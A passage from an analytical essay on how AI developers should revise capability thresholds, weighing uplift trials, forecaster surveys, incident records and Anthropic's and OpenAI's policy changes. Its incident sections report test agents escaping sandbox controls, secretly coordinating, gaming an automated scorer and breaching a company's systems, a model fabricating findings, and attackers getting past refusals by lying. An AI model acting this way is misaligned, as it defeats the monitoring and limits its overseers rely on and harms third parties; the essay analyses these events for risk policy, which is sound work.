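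A developer could accept both this result and the null result in Boston, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may fail to recognise bad advice or not know what to ask next, and that watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text cannot. Both of their groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. On this view, the computer study measures a step that AI has already made easy, and a threshold about making weapons should depend on the steps that remain hard.

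*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts some doubt on that explanation. It reanalyzes the volunteers' AI conversations and notebooks from the Boston trial, focusing on a task in which people had to choose materials, which they could do at the computer, before doing the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with correct advice. But many of the failures came before the stage where manual skill mattered, and the models had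 often given wrong advice.

### From a trial to a risk estimate

A survey of forecasters gives some idea of how much a laboratory result should change an estimate of real danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the Boston results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, and were less accurate than the other two groups.

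The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned how little AI had helped, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1 would produce that fall in the median. Asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled their original estimate of the risk. The increase must be smaller than the uplift partly because the estimate also covers accidents and attacks in which beginners with chatbots play no role. Even so, a developer shouldn't put a trial's ratio directly into a risk formula as if the volunteers were attackers.

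### What a study needs before it can raise a threshold

A company that wants to raise a threshold because a study found little uplift should be able to show four things about the study.

1. It had enough participants to exclude the uplift that matters. If a doubling matters, the whole confidence interval should be below 2. The upper end of the interval in the Boston trial was 2.62.
2. It used a current model with the safeguards off. Volunteers whose requests a filter blocked would reveal only how well the filter works.
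3. The volunteers matched the people named in the threshold, in resources as well as education. The Boston group was close to Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds". But an earlier version of that threshold, from 2024, assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to work, whereas the volunteers had 156 hours.
4. The baseline did not drift, so the control group could not use last year's chatbots.

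The third requirement rules out most existing evidence for thresholds about experts. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organiser of the Boston trial expects studies of expert teams designing new weapons to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is original research. Even a large trial with undergraduates is therefore poor evidence for changing a threshold about help to specialists.

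A fixed baseline is also difficult to maintain. The Frontier Model Forum worries that comparing every model with the resources of a set year will become too inflexible as the world changes. Researchers also cannot give volunteers the internet of 2021 or 2023, so the control group in Boston used the internet of 2025 with AI summaries in search results blocked. Including a group without AI in every trial is probably the closest practical substitute for a fixed baseline.

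Even a study that met all four requirements would cover only the steps it tested. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evaluation because a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive.

### Models change faster than trials

The requirement for a current model is the hardest to meet. When Anthropic explained in February 2026 why it had rewritten its policy, it complained that more powerful models are available by the time wet-lab studies finish. This happened in the Boston trial. Four new frontier models launched while it ran, according to METR's essay, and volunteers gained access to one of them only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Setting up the trial had already taken a team of four more than a year.

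Quick tests can no longer stand in for uplift studies. They used to be good evidence that a model was safe, because a model that did worse than experts on virology questions probably could not coach a beginner through the work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score is weak evidence of danger, since a model may score well whether or not it could help a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, and those results don't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high.

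Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards. This is a sensible way to apply a threshold under uncertainty, and it requires less evidence than changing the threshold would. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Results like these can justify caution about one model. But a developer that raised the threshold because it could not tell whether its models had crossed it would be treating a lack of good evidence as evidence of safety.

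METR's essay proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests still predict real uplift. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model is cheap once the volunteers are in place. The organiser who wrote the essay considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. He also accepts that the plan works only for releases a company can partly undo. If a trial later shows more uplift than expected, a company can strengthen the filters on a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

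### What an old null result can show

The Boston trial probably wouldn't justify a developer's decision in late 2026 to raise its weapons threshold. The trial is mainly evidence about whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed the existing threshold, and they probably fell short of any threshold that required very large help to beginners. To justify raising the threshold, the developer would need evidence that a model with the ability the threshold describes adds less risk than people thought. Tests of a model without that ability can't provide this evidence.

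The answer is different if the threshold describes knowledge instead of practical help. Suppose the threshold applied to any model that beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions. Some of the models in the trial could do this, yet beginners using them did not clearly outperform the control group. That result would be evidence that the threshold was too strict, but it would not settle the question because the trial couldn't exclude a doubling.

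How long a null result stays useful also depends on why the volunteers failed. If they lacked manual skills that no written advice can convey, the result should apply to later chatbots too. If the models gave bad advice, the result stops applying when better models arrive. Rodriguez and colleagues checked newer models against the old conversations and found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models had made. This check is much faster than running another trial, and a developer that relies on an old null result should at least do it. People may also get better at using the models they already have. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

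The control group's results should stay valid longer, because they don't depend on any AI model. According to the essay for METR, people had disagreed sharply about what novices could do unaided, and the trial provided a first measurement of their success rate, 6.6%. A developer that had assumed 12%, as the median forecaster did, could correct its estimate without waiting for a new trial. It would then expect a model that doubled the success rate to add about 7 percentage points in a trial like this one, instead of 12.

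A positive result on an old model stays relevant longer than a null one, since newer models will usually help at least as much. If the model that gave the dangerous help had not yet reached the threshold, the result supports lowering it. If the model already had, the result supports keeping the threshold where it is.

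## Incidents and the absence of incidents

An incident is a case in which an AI model was involved in real harm or a serious attempt at it. It is evidence that some people attempt attacks of their own accord, and an uplift study can't show how many would. If the attack succeeded, the whole chain of steps worked against a real target. If the model had safeguards, the developer also learns that the safeguards failed at least once.

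An incident has no control group, so nobody knows how the attackers would have done without the model. A single incident also can't show how often such incidents happen unless someone has counted the times one could have happened and didn't.

### An espionage campaign using Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The operators got past the model's refusals by lying about the purpose of the work.

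The campaign is good evidence about two inputs to the risk formula. Capable attackers wanted this kind of help, and the safeguards did not stop them before they had done some damage. It is much weaker evidence about success rates. If the group got into four of the 30 targets, for example, a state-backed group might have got into the same four with human hackers alone, in which case the model added nothing to its success rate. Anthropic reported that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and that Claude sometimes exaggerated or fabricated its findings. The model may have helped mainly by saving labour, which would let the same group attack more targets.

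The frequency of such campaigns is also unknown, because Anthropic could count only those it caught on its own models.

Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and had no threshold for them. The campaign was a reason to consider adding one but gave little indication of how high to set it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the controls. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage,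 was a research model trained to be highly persistent and never meant for release.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and the investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators write that they note every redaction important to their conclusions.

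In this case it is easier to tell whether the attack depended on the model, because it would not have happened without the agents. But the formula for misuse starts with the number of people who make a serious attempt, which here was zero. A developer that wants to include such events has to count attempts by models.

The rate is harder to estimate because the 700 agents did not act independently. They shared tools and stolen credentials, and many joined because others already had, so they are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but dividing 700 by that number would not give a reliable rate.

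OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. That explains why the breach happened in this test, but parts of the combination had already occurred in May, when agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet by routes OpenAI had not intended.

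### Whether OpenAI has moved a threshold

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the breach and to OpenAI's finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala).

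The rewritten framework did not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The newest public version seems to be version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the announcement of that version when OpenAI declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI has since published other documents that could be mistaken for the rewrite. *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, is about safeguards. These safeguards include training without an internet connection and a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, as reported in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI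 готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. This industry proposal does not change OpenAI's own thresholds.

OpenAI therefore does not appear to have changed any threshold in its framework because of the breach. There is a good argument that it didn't need to. The action plan in its incident report covers security, monitoring, training better-behaved models and incident response, all of which are safeguards. OpenAI also reran the test with the software and instructions that its customers' models get, and found that the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. Those experiments are preliminary, but the same models, with the same abilities, did far less harm in a different setup, which suggests that the safeguards were at fault.

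The opposing argument starts from the fact that the breach happened during development, when only models at the Critical threshold need safeguards. OpenAI had not classified either model as Critical, since Astra was the first to receive that label. Either the research model had met the Critical threshold without OpenAI realising it, or a model can do serious damage during development without meeting it. The first would be an error in testing or judgment, which would not require rewording the threshold. The second would be a reason to lower the threshold, or to require safeguards during development at the High level.

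The definition does not clearly decide between them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises it as finding unknown flaws in secure systems, or carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. The agents found unknown flaws and broke into what OpenAI calls hardened production environments. But they did it as a group, and METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. If a threshold describes what "a model" can do and testers run one agent at a time, a model could pass the test and still be dangerous when many agents run together. Rewording the threshold to cover groups of agents would lower it for such a model.

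OpenAI could also add a threshold for a model's ability to evade its developer's controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already lists this under loss of control, but it is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI has already set a stricter requirement outside the framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. This works like a capability threshold below Critical, defined by comparison with an existing product. It is also a sensible response to the breach. OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model this way because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could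 do.

### What three quiet years can show

A developer may also want to cite the absence of incidents as evidence. It could argue that its threshold is too strict because its models have been on sale for three years and nobody has used them to cause a catastrophe.

To see how much this is worth, suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

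(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 trials without a catastrophe, the true chance could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 per trial. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* such trials is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. The same reasoning works for time. If catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is exp(−*r* × *t*), which is 5% when *r* × *t* is about 3. The upper bound after three years without a catastrophe is therefore about one a year.

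In the invented example, the developer tolerated 0.002 added attacks a year. To bring the upper bound down to that level, it would need 3 ÷ 0.002, or 1,500, quiet years. It could instead compare how likely the quiet years are with a harmless model and with one that adds 0.01 attacks a year. Three quiet years are exp(0.03), or 1.03, times as likely with the harmless model. The developer needed this ratio to reach 25 before it could drop the safeguards, which would take about 320 quiet years.

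Even this is generous, because it treats the three years as alike. If the models on sale in the first two years were much weaker, those years are poor evidence about the current year.

The absence of incidents is more informative when the danger, if real, would show up often, so it can help to justify raising a threshold for frequent crimes but is close to useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose a threat model predicts that releasing a model without safeguards will cause ten detectable break-ins a month. If the developer releases it and a month passes without any, that result is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely if the model causes no break-ins as if the prediction is right. The developer could then reasonably raise a threshold that rested on the prediction, provided it would have noticed the break-ins.

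### Incidents that nobody counts

OpenAI's own record shows that a developer cannot be relied on to notice an incident. According to OpenAI, the unintended route to the internet was first used successfully on May 26, and an internal team saw some of the activity around that time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

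When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in only on July 20, when it was investigating a different alert and found credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation. The attack was noisy, and Hugging Face was looking for intruders. A crime committed with discreet advice from a chatbot would be much harder to trace to a model.

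Disclosure also depends on who looks for incidents. Kanchwala reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Before that announcement, a count of public incidents would have missed those breaches.

Better detection can increase the number of recorded incidents. In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet during training, and the new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. A developer with monitoring like this will record more incidents than one without it, even if its models are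 no more dangerous, so comparing raw counts across companies or years would penalise developers for monitoring more closely.

Safeguards distort the count in the other direction by preventing some incidents. In the invented example, they stop 90% of assisted attempts. If investigators also trace only half of the remaining attacks to the model, the count includes just one in 20 of the attacks that an unguarded model would add. Three years with no counted attacks, which seemed to put the limit at one attack a year, are then compatible with 20 a year without safeguards. If the developer treats the lack of incidents as a reason to raise the threshold and drops the safeguards, it may allow the attacks that the safeguards were preventing.

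Developers can make the record more useful by counting events that are more common than catastrophes, such as blocked requests, banned accounts and attempts by agents to leave their test environments. These counts are evidence about how often people or models attempt something harmful. They are also biased, because thousands of blocked requests may come from curious students and very few from attackers. But a developer that publishes the counts and explains how it looked for these events gives outsiders more evidence than one that says only that nothing has gone wrong.

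### Whether one incident should count for more than years of quiet

The same arithmetic supports treating incidents and quiet years differently. In the invented example, 0.002 attacks a year succeed without AI, and an unguarded model raises that to 0.012 if the danger is real. A successful attack within a year is therefore about six times as likely if the danger is real, while a quiet year is only 1.01 times as likely if it isn't. A developer that had put the chance of danger at 0.5% would raise its estimate to about 3% after a single attack. It should then tighten the threshold, because 3% is above the 1% cutoff, which is set low because missing a real danger is much worse than tightening needlessly.

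Waiting for a second incident to estimate a rate may also be too dangerous. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." If the next such event could be far worse, the developer should act on a rough estimate based on the first incident.

Critics can reply that people overreact to vivid single cases, because they remember a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents but not the thousands of tests in which nothing happened. With many companies running many models, some striking failure is likely even if each model is fairly safe, so a developer should ask how surprising it is that an incident happened somewhere, as well as how surprising it is in this model. People can also mistake a model's involvement in an attack for uplift. Once most criminals use chatbots for routine work,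 the records of an attack will be about equally likely to show chatbot use whether or not the chatbot helped, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

Overreaction can also mean choosing the wrong remedy. If a faulty barrier around a test environment caused the incident, lowering a threshold for every customer would burden people who had nothing to do with it and might leave the barrier broken.

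These are good reasons to investigate before making a lasting change, but weaker reasons to do nothing in the meantime. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer can take provisional precautions during that time, as OpenAI did when it paused some training for two weeks in August. For a threshold, this would mean lowering it at once and setting a date to review the change. If the investigation then found that the model had made no difference, or that a repaired safeguard dealt with the whole problem, the developer could restore the old threshold based on those findings, without waiting for years to pass without an incident.

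## Improved threat models

A developer can also revise a threshold without a new trial or incident, because it has changed its mind about how the harm would happen. It may review the steps of an attack and find that the threshold describes an ability attackers don't need, assumes the wrong attackers, or concerns a step that was never the hard one.

Any of these mistakes can justify revising a threshold in either direction. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the industry's hacking thresholds concentrate on new and spectacular abilities, such as breaking into a fully patched corporate network without human help. Meanwhile, AI may make ordinary attacks such as phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, much cheaper. A developer persuaded by this argument would add a threshold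 or lower one. But learning that hands-on laboratory skill is the hardest step, as in the earlier example, could justify raising one.

Of the reasons for changing a threshold, an improved threat model is the easiest to abuse because it can consist entirely of argument. AI models have uneven abilities, so the newest model nearly always does some step of an attack badly. A developer free to decide which step matters can pick that one, then pick another when the next model gets better at it. Outsiders often can't check the choice because publishing a detailed path to a biological weapon would be dangerous.

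Suppose a developer that wants to raise a threshold would find a persuasive argument for doing so 95% of the time if the threshold were too strict, and 90% of the time if it were about right. Finding such an argument is then only weak evidence that the threshold is too strict, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 to 1, and should barely change anyone's estimate. To change their estimate by more than that, readers need something in the argument that they can check.

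### From replication threshold to checkpoint

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. The policy defined this as succeeding at half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert about two to eight hours. The tasks were meant to be simpler precursors of real replication and test abilities such as acquiring money and navigating computer systems.

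In October 2024, version 2.0 turned this threshold into the checkpoint described earlier, which leads to more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic made the change because it had come to believe that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered," did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

That is plausible. ASL-3 safeguards are mostly filters, access controls and security against theft, so they are better suited to stopping people from misusing or stealing a model than to stopping a model from copying itself. And a model that could do half of a set of precursor tasks might still be far from able to survive on its own. But Anthropic made neither argument in the changelog. It stated its old and new beliefs without mentioning any experiment, expert advice or error in its earlier reasoning that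 prompted the change.

Critics mostly objected that version 2.0 replaced the 50% figure with the company's judgment, which would let Anthropic change the standard as its models improved. Defenders answered that the figure had never been as firm as it looked, because the five tasks listed in 2023 were placeholders that Anthropic expected to change. Both sides had a point, but neither point settles whether a model that is beginning to be able to replicate needs stronger safeguards, since Anthropic could have kept the figure and still been wrong about the danger.

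The same update also added the automated-research threshold, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic reasoned that AI systems able to speed up AI development might cause advances too fast for it to assess, and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also had a new threshold for autonomous models, based on the different worry that a model with wide access to sensitive systems might sabotage the work of people who relied on it, for example by interfering with the training of its successors. Anthropic thinks this threat model already applies to some models it sells. A company is more believable when rethinking a threat can lead it to set a threshold its own products cross, and not only to relax its rules.

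However, Anthropic has since removed part of this tightening. In March 2025 it set one of its automated-research thresholds at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but its current policy has no threshold at that level.

### The novel-weapons threshold, clause by clause

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 (May 2026) and kept the new text in version 3.4. In the table, "agent" means the chemical or organism in the weapon, and the last column treats each change in isolation.

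| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for" scarce human expertise | raises |
| Work the help must cover | creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | everything from designing the agent to spreading it | raises |
| Person the model replaces | none named | one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds") | raises |
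| Team | any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts | a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | unclear |
| Baseline | none stated | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | probably lowers |
| Damage | "far beyond" COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse | lowers |

The change to the damage clause clearly lowers the threshold, because the new text covers a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 and the old text did not. The 2023 baseline probably lowers it too, since the old text did not rule out comparing a new model with chatbots already on sale.

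The description of the team could raise or lower the threshold. A team with more money needs less help from a model, which would lower the threshold. But the old text mentioned a moderately resourced team only as an example, so richer teams already counted. The new example also replaces experts with recent PhDs, who may need more help from the model, and that would raise the threshold.

The remaining changes raise the threshold, and they reinforce one another. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it helped significantly. Now it must substitute for someone who may be one of only a few hundred such people in the world, and the team must be able to do the whole job with it. A model that saved the team two years of work but still left it needing that person would no longer cross the threshold.

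### Whether the threshold rose

As written, the revision raises the threshold for some models and lowers it for others. A hypothetical model that halves the time an expert team needs to build a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but cannot replace the team's lead scientist, would cross the old threshold but not the new one. A model that can replace the lead scientist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the new one.

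Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass. That overlooks the damage clause, but he is right about existing models, which are much more like the first imaginary model. A month before the revision, Anthropic wrote that many models already gave significant help on a literal reading of the old text. By its own account, none of its models had reached the new threshold. Anthropic has since treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not as having crossed the novel-weapons threshold, and it says Claude Opus 5.5 has not crossed that threshold either. The revision therefore raised the threshold in practice for the models of 2026, although it could lower it for some future model.

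Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the update "revises" the threshold. But in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the first model it assessed under the new text, Anthropic printed both versions side by side and called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold." It added that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one.

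This reassurance is weaker than it looks, because models below the old threshold would also be below the new one if Anthropic had simply raised the threshold. To show that the change was only a clarification, Anthropic would have had to argue that any model below the new threshold is also below the old one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong essay, makes a similar objection, that Opus 4.8 falling short of the new threshold does not show whether it reached the old one.

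Anthropic's earlier practice partly supports calling the revision a "clarification". Under the old text, it had judged Claude Mythos Preview to be below the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad. Those are the skills of a leading scientist, so Anthropic was already applying something close to the new test. The revision may be an honest record of its practice, but until May the public could read only the old text, which set a lower bar.

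The new text also reduced what Anthropic had to find out. In the card, Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. This would have been a central question under the old threshold, but the new one allowed Anthropic to leave it open. Anthropic ran only automated tests for these weapons, without human trials or attempts by experts to draw dangerous help from the model, because Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview. The LessWrong essay questions whether this comparison was enough, since Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on parts of two biology tests and the threshold had changed in the meantime.

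A higher threshold postpones further measures, but the practical stakes are moderate because Opus 4.8 already has filters against help with known weapons. If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as those filters to more kinds of use and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early. For that stage, it also recommends industry-wide security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

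### One barrier or many

Mowshowitz disagrees more deeply with the threat model. He argues that the lack of a top virologist is only one of many barriers that together protect the public, and that a well-funded state might have a chance with only second-tier virologists. He also doubts that a model would have to help with the whole job.

Suppose, for illustration, that making a weapon takes five steps and a team has a 50% chance of completing each. The team completes all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A model that raises each chance to 70% increases this to about 17% (0.7⁵), making the team more than five times as likely to succeed without replacing anybody. The old threshold would cover this model, but the new one would miss it.

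Now suppose the team has a 90% chance at four of the steps but only a 1% chance at the design step, which needs a rare specialist. The team then succeeds 0.66% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.01). Perfect help with the four easier steps would raise that only to 1%, while a model that raised the design step to 50% would make success 50 times as likely. If real cases are like this, Anthropic's new text describes the right ability, and models that made little difference would have crossed the threshold under the old text.

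Which view is closer to the truth depends on how weapons programmes fail. Mowshowitz gives no data for his view. Anthropic gave none for its own in the changelog or the card's explanation of the change, even though it states as fact in the new text that scarce expertise "is currently the primary barrier."

### Tests for a new threat model

A developer that revises a threshold on these grounds should be able to say which belief it gave up and why. For replication, Anthropic named the belief but not the reason. OpenAI seems to have given neither in a case that Jackson and colleagues describe. Its 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues write that the reason is unknown.

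A good threat model should also predict something nobody has observed yet. If scarce expertise is the main barrier, teams of recent PhDs should usually fail at a difficult but harmless design problem, even with plenty of money and a good laboratory. They should do much better once a world-leading specialist joins them. Researchers could test this without AI. If the teams succeeded without the specialist, Anthropic's threshold would be based on the wrong barrier.

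Anthropic already has tests that compare its models with skilled people. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave an RNA sequence design task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Opus 4.8 scored below the 75th percentile of this group at designing sequences but above the 90th at predicting how well sequences would work. Anthropic regards the task as a necessary but insufficient early indicator. The new text has the advantage of allowing such comparisons, whereas "significantly help" doesn't specify whom to compare a model with. The comparisons show how close a model is to a specialist, but they cannot show whether the lack of a specialist is what stops attackers.

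A new threat model is also more credible if outside experts reach it independently. If biologists read a company's argument and find it reasonable, that is some evidence, but it is stronger evidence if they are asked where weapons programmes get stuck and give the same answer without knowing what the company hoped to hear. Anthropic cited no outside experts in its changelog entries for either revision.

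A better threat model should identify dangers that the old one missed as well as false alarms. A developer that revises its threat models and only ever finds thresholds to relax has probably not looked as hard for missed dangers as for false alarms. The replication change does fairly well by this standard. The weapons change does less well. It now also covers less destructive weapons, but it leaves no threshold for a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing anyone.

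Anthropic could have kept the old text as an earlier threshold with milder requirements. It has acknowledged that such thresholds may make sense for automated research. At the least, it could assess its next few models against both texts and publish both results, which would take little extra work. Mowshowitz hoped Anthropic would say so if a model crossed only the old threshold, though he did not think Opus 4.8 had.

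### Putting the guesses in the open

Anthropic and Mowshowitz can disagree about barriers indefinitely if neither has to give probabilities. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network, which would require them because it is a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. Each node represents something uncertain, such as how convincing a model's phishing messages are, and an arrow between two nodes means that one influences the other. A node with no arrows leading into it gets a starting probability. Every other node gets a table with a probability for each combination of the things that influence it. When evidence about one node arrives, an algorithm updates the probabilities of the others.

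Jackson and colleagues break phishing down into nodes such as the credibility of the message and the rate at which defences detect it. A much smaller network, with invented numbers, is enough to show one step. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model's messages are as convincing as an expert's in real use, and a 30% chance that defences are weak. The table gives the chance that phishing losses exceed the tolerated level:

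| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level messages | 80% | 30% |
| Poorer messages | 20% | 5% |

If the messages are expert-level, the chance is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30%, or 45%. If they are poorer, it is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. The overall chance is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 9.5%, or about 24%.

Then a trial finds that people click on links in the model's messages as often as on links in messages by human experts. Jackson and colleagues cite a real study with this result, in which 54% of people clicked, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose that such a finding is 90% likely if the model's messages are expert-level in real use and 20% likely if they are not. The chance that they are expert-level rises from 40% to

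(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%

and the overall chance of intolerable losses rises to 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 9.5%, or 36%.

Now suppose the developer revises its threat model, deciding that strong defences would stop even most expert-level messages, and changes the 30% in the table to 10%. The overall chance drops to 26%, so one new guess has undone most of the effect of an experiment. Readers of a written policy might learn only that the developer's understanding of the threat had improved, but with a published network they could see which number had changed and ask why.

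Many of the numbers have to come from experts, because data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce. Researchers have formal methods for collecting expert estimates and combining them into one probability distribution. Cooke's method, for example, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Jackson and colleagues also describe treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary sample, with a larger sample for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of attacks get past the defences, and is confident enough that we count this as five successes in 50 attacks. If real records then show six successes in 20, the combined estimate is 11 in 70, or 16%. With an imaginary sample of only ten, it would be seven in 30, or 23%. An overconfident expert can therefore outweigh the data. Specialists are also not always good forecasters, as the virologists'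 predictions for the Boston trial showed.

Jackson and colleagues warn that industry may exaggerate threats such as phishing in its reports to drive up demand. They also warn that networks often treat each node as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. They suggest checking whether a network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

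They consider the method particularly well suited to hacking, where organisations have invested heavily in collecting incident data. A network for novel biological weapons would consist almost entirely of guesses. It could still be useful, because the case for Anthropic's revision depends heavily on one of those guesses, about how often a well-funded team would fail for lack of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic could ask outside biologists to estimate that number without telling them which answer would support a higher threshold.

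## Stronger safeguards

A developer has more control over its safeguards than over anything else in the risk formula. It can't change how many people attempt an attack, but it can build a better filter and then argue that its capability threshold should go up because more attempts will fail.

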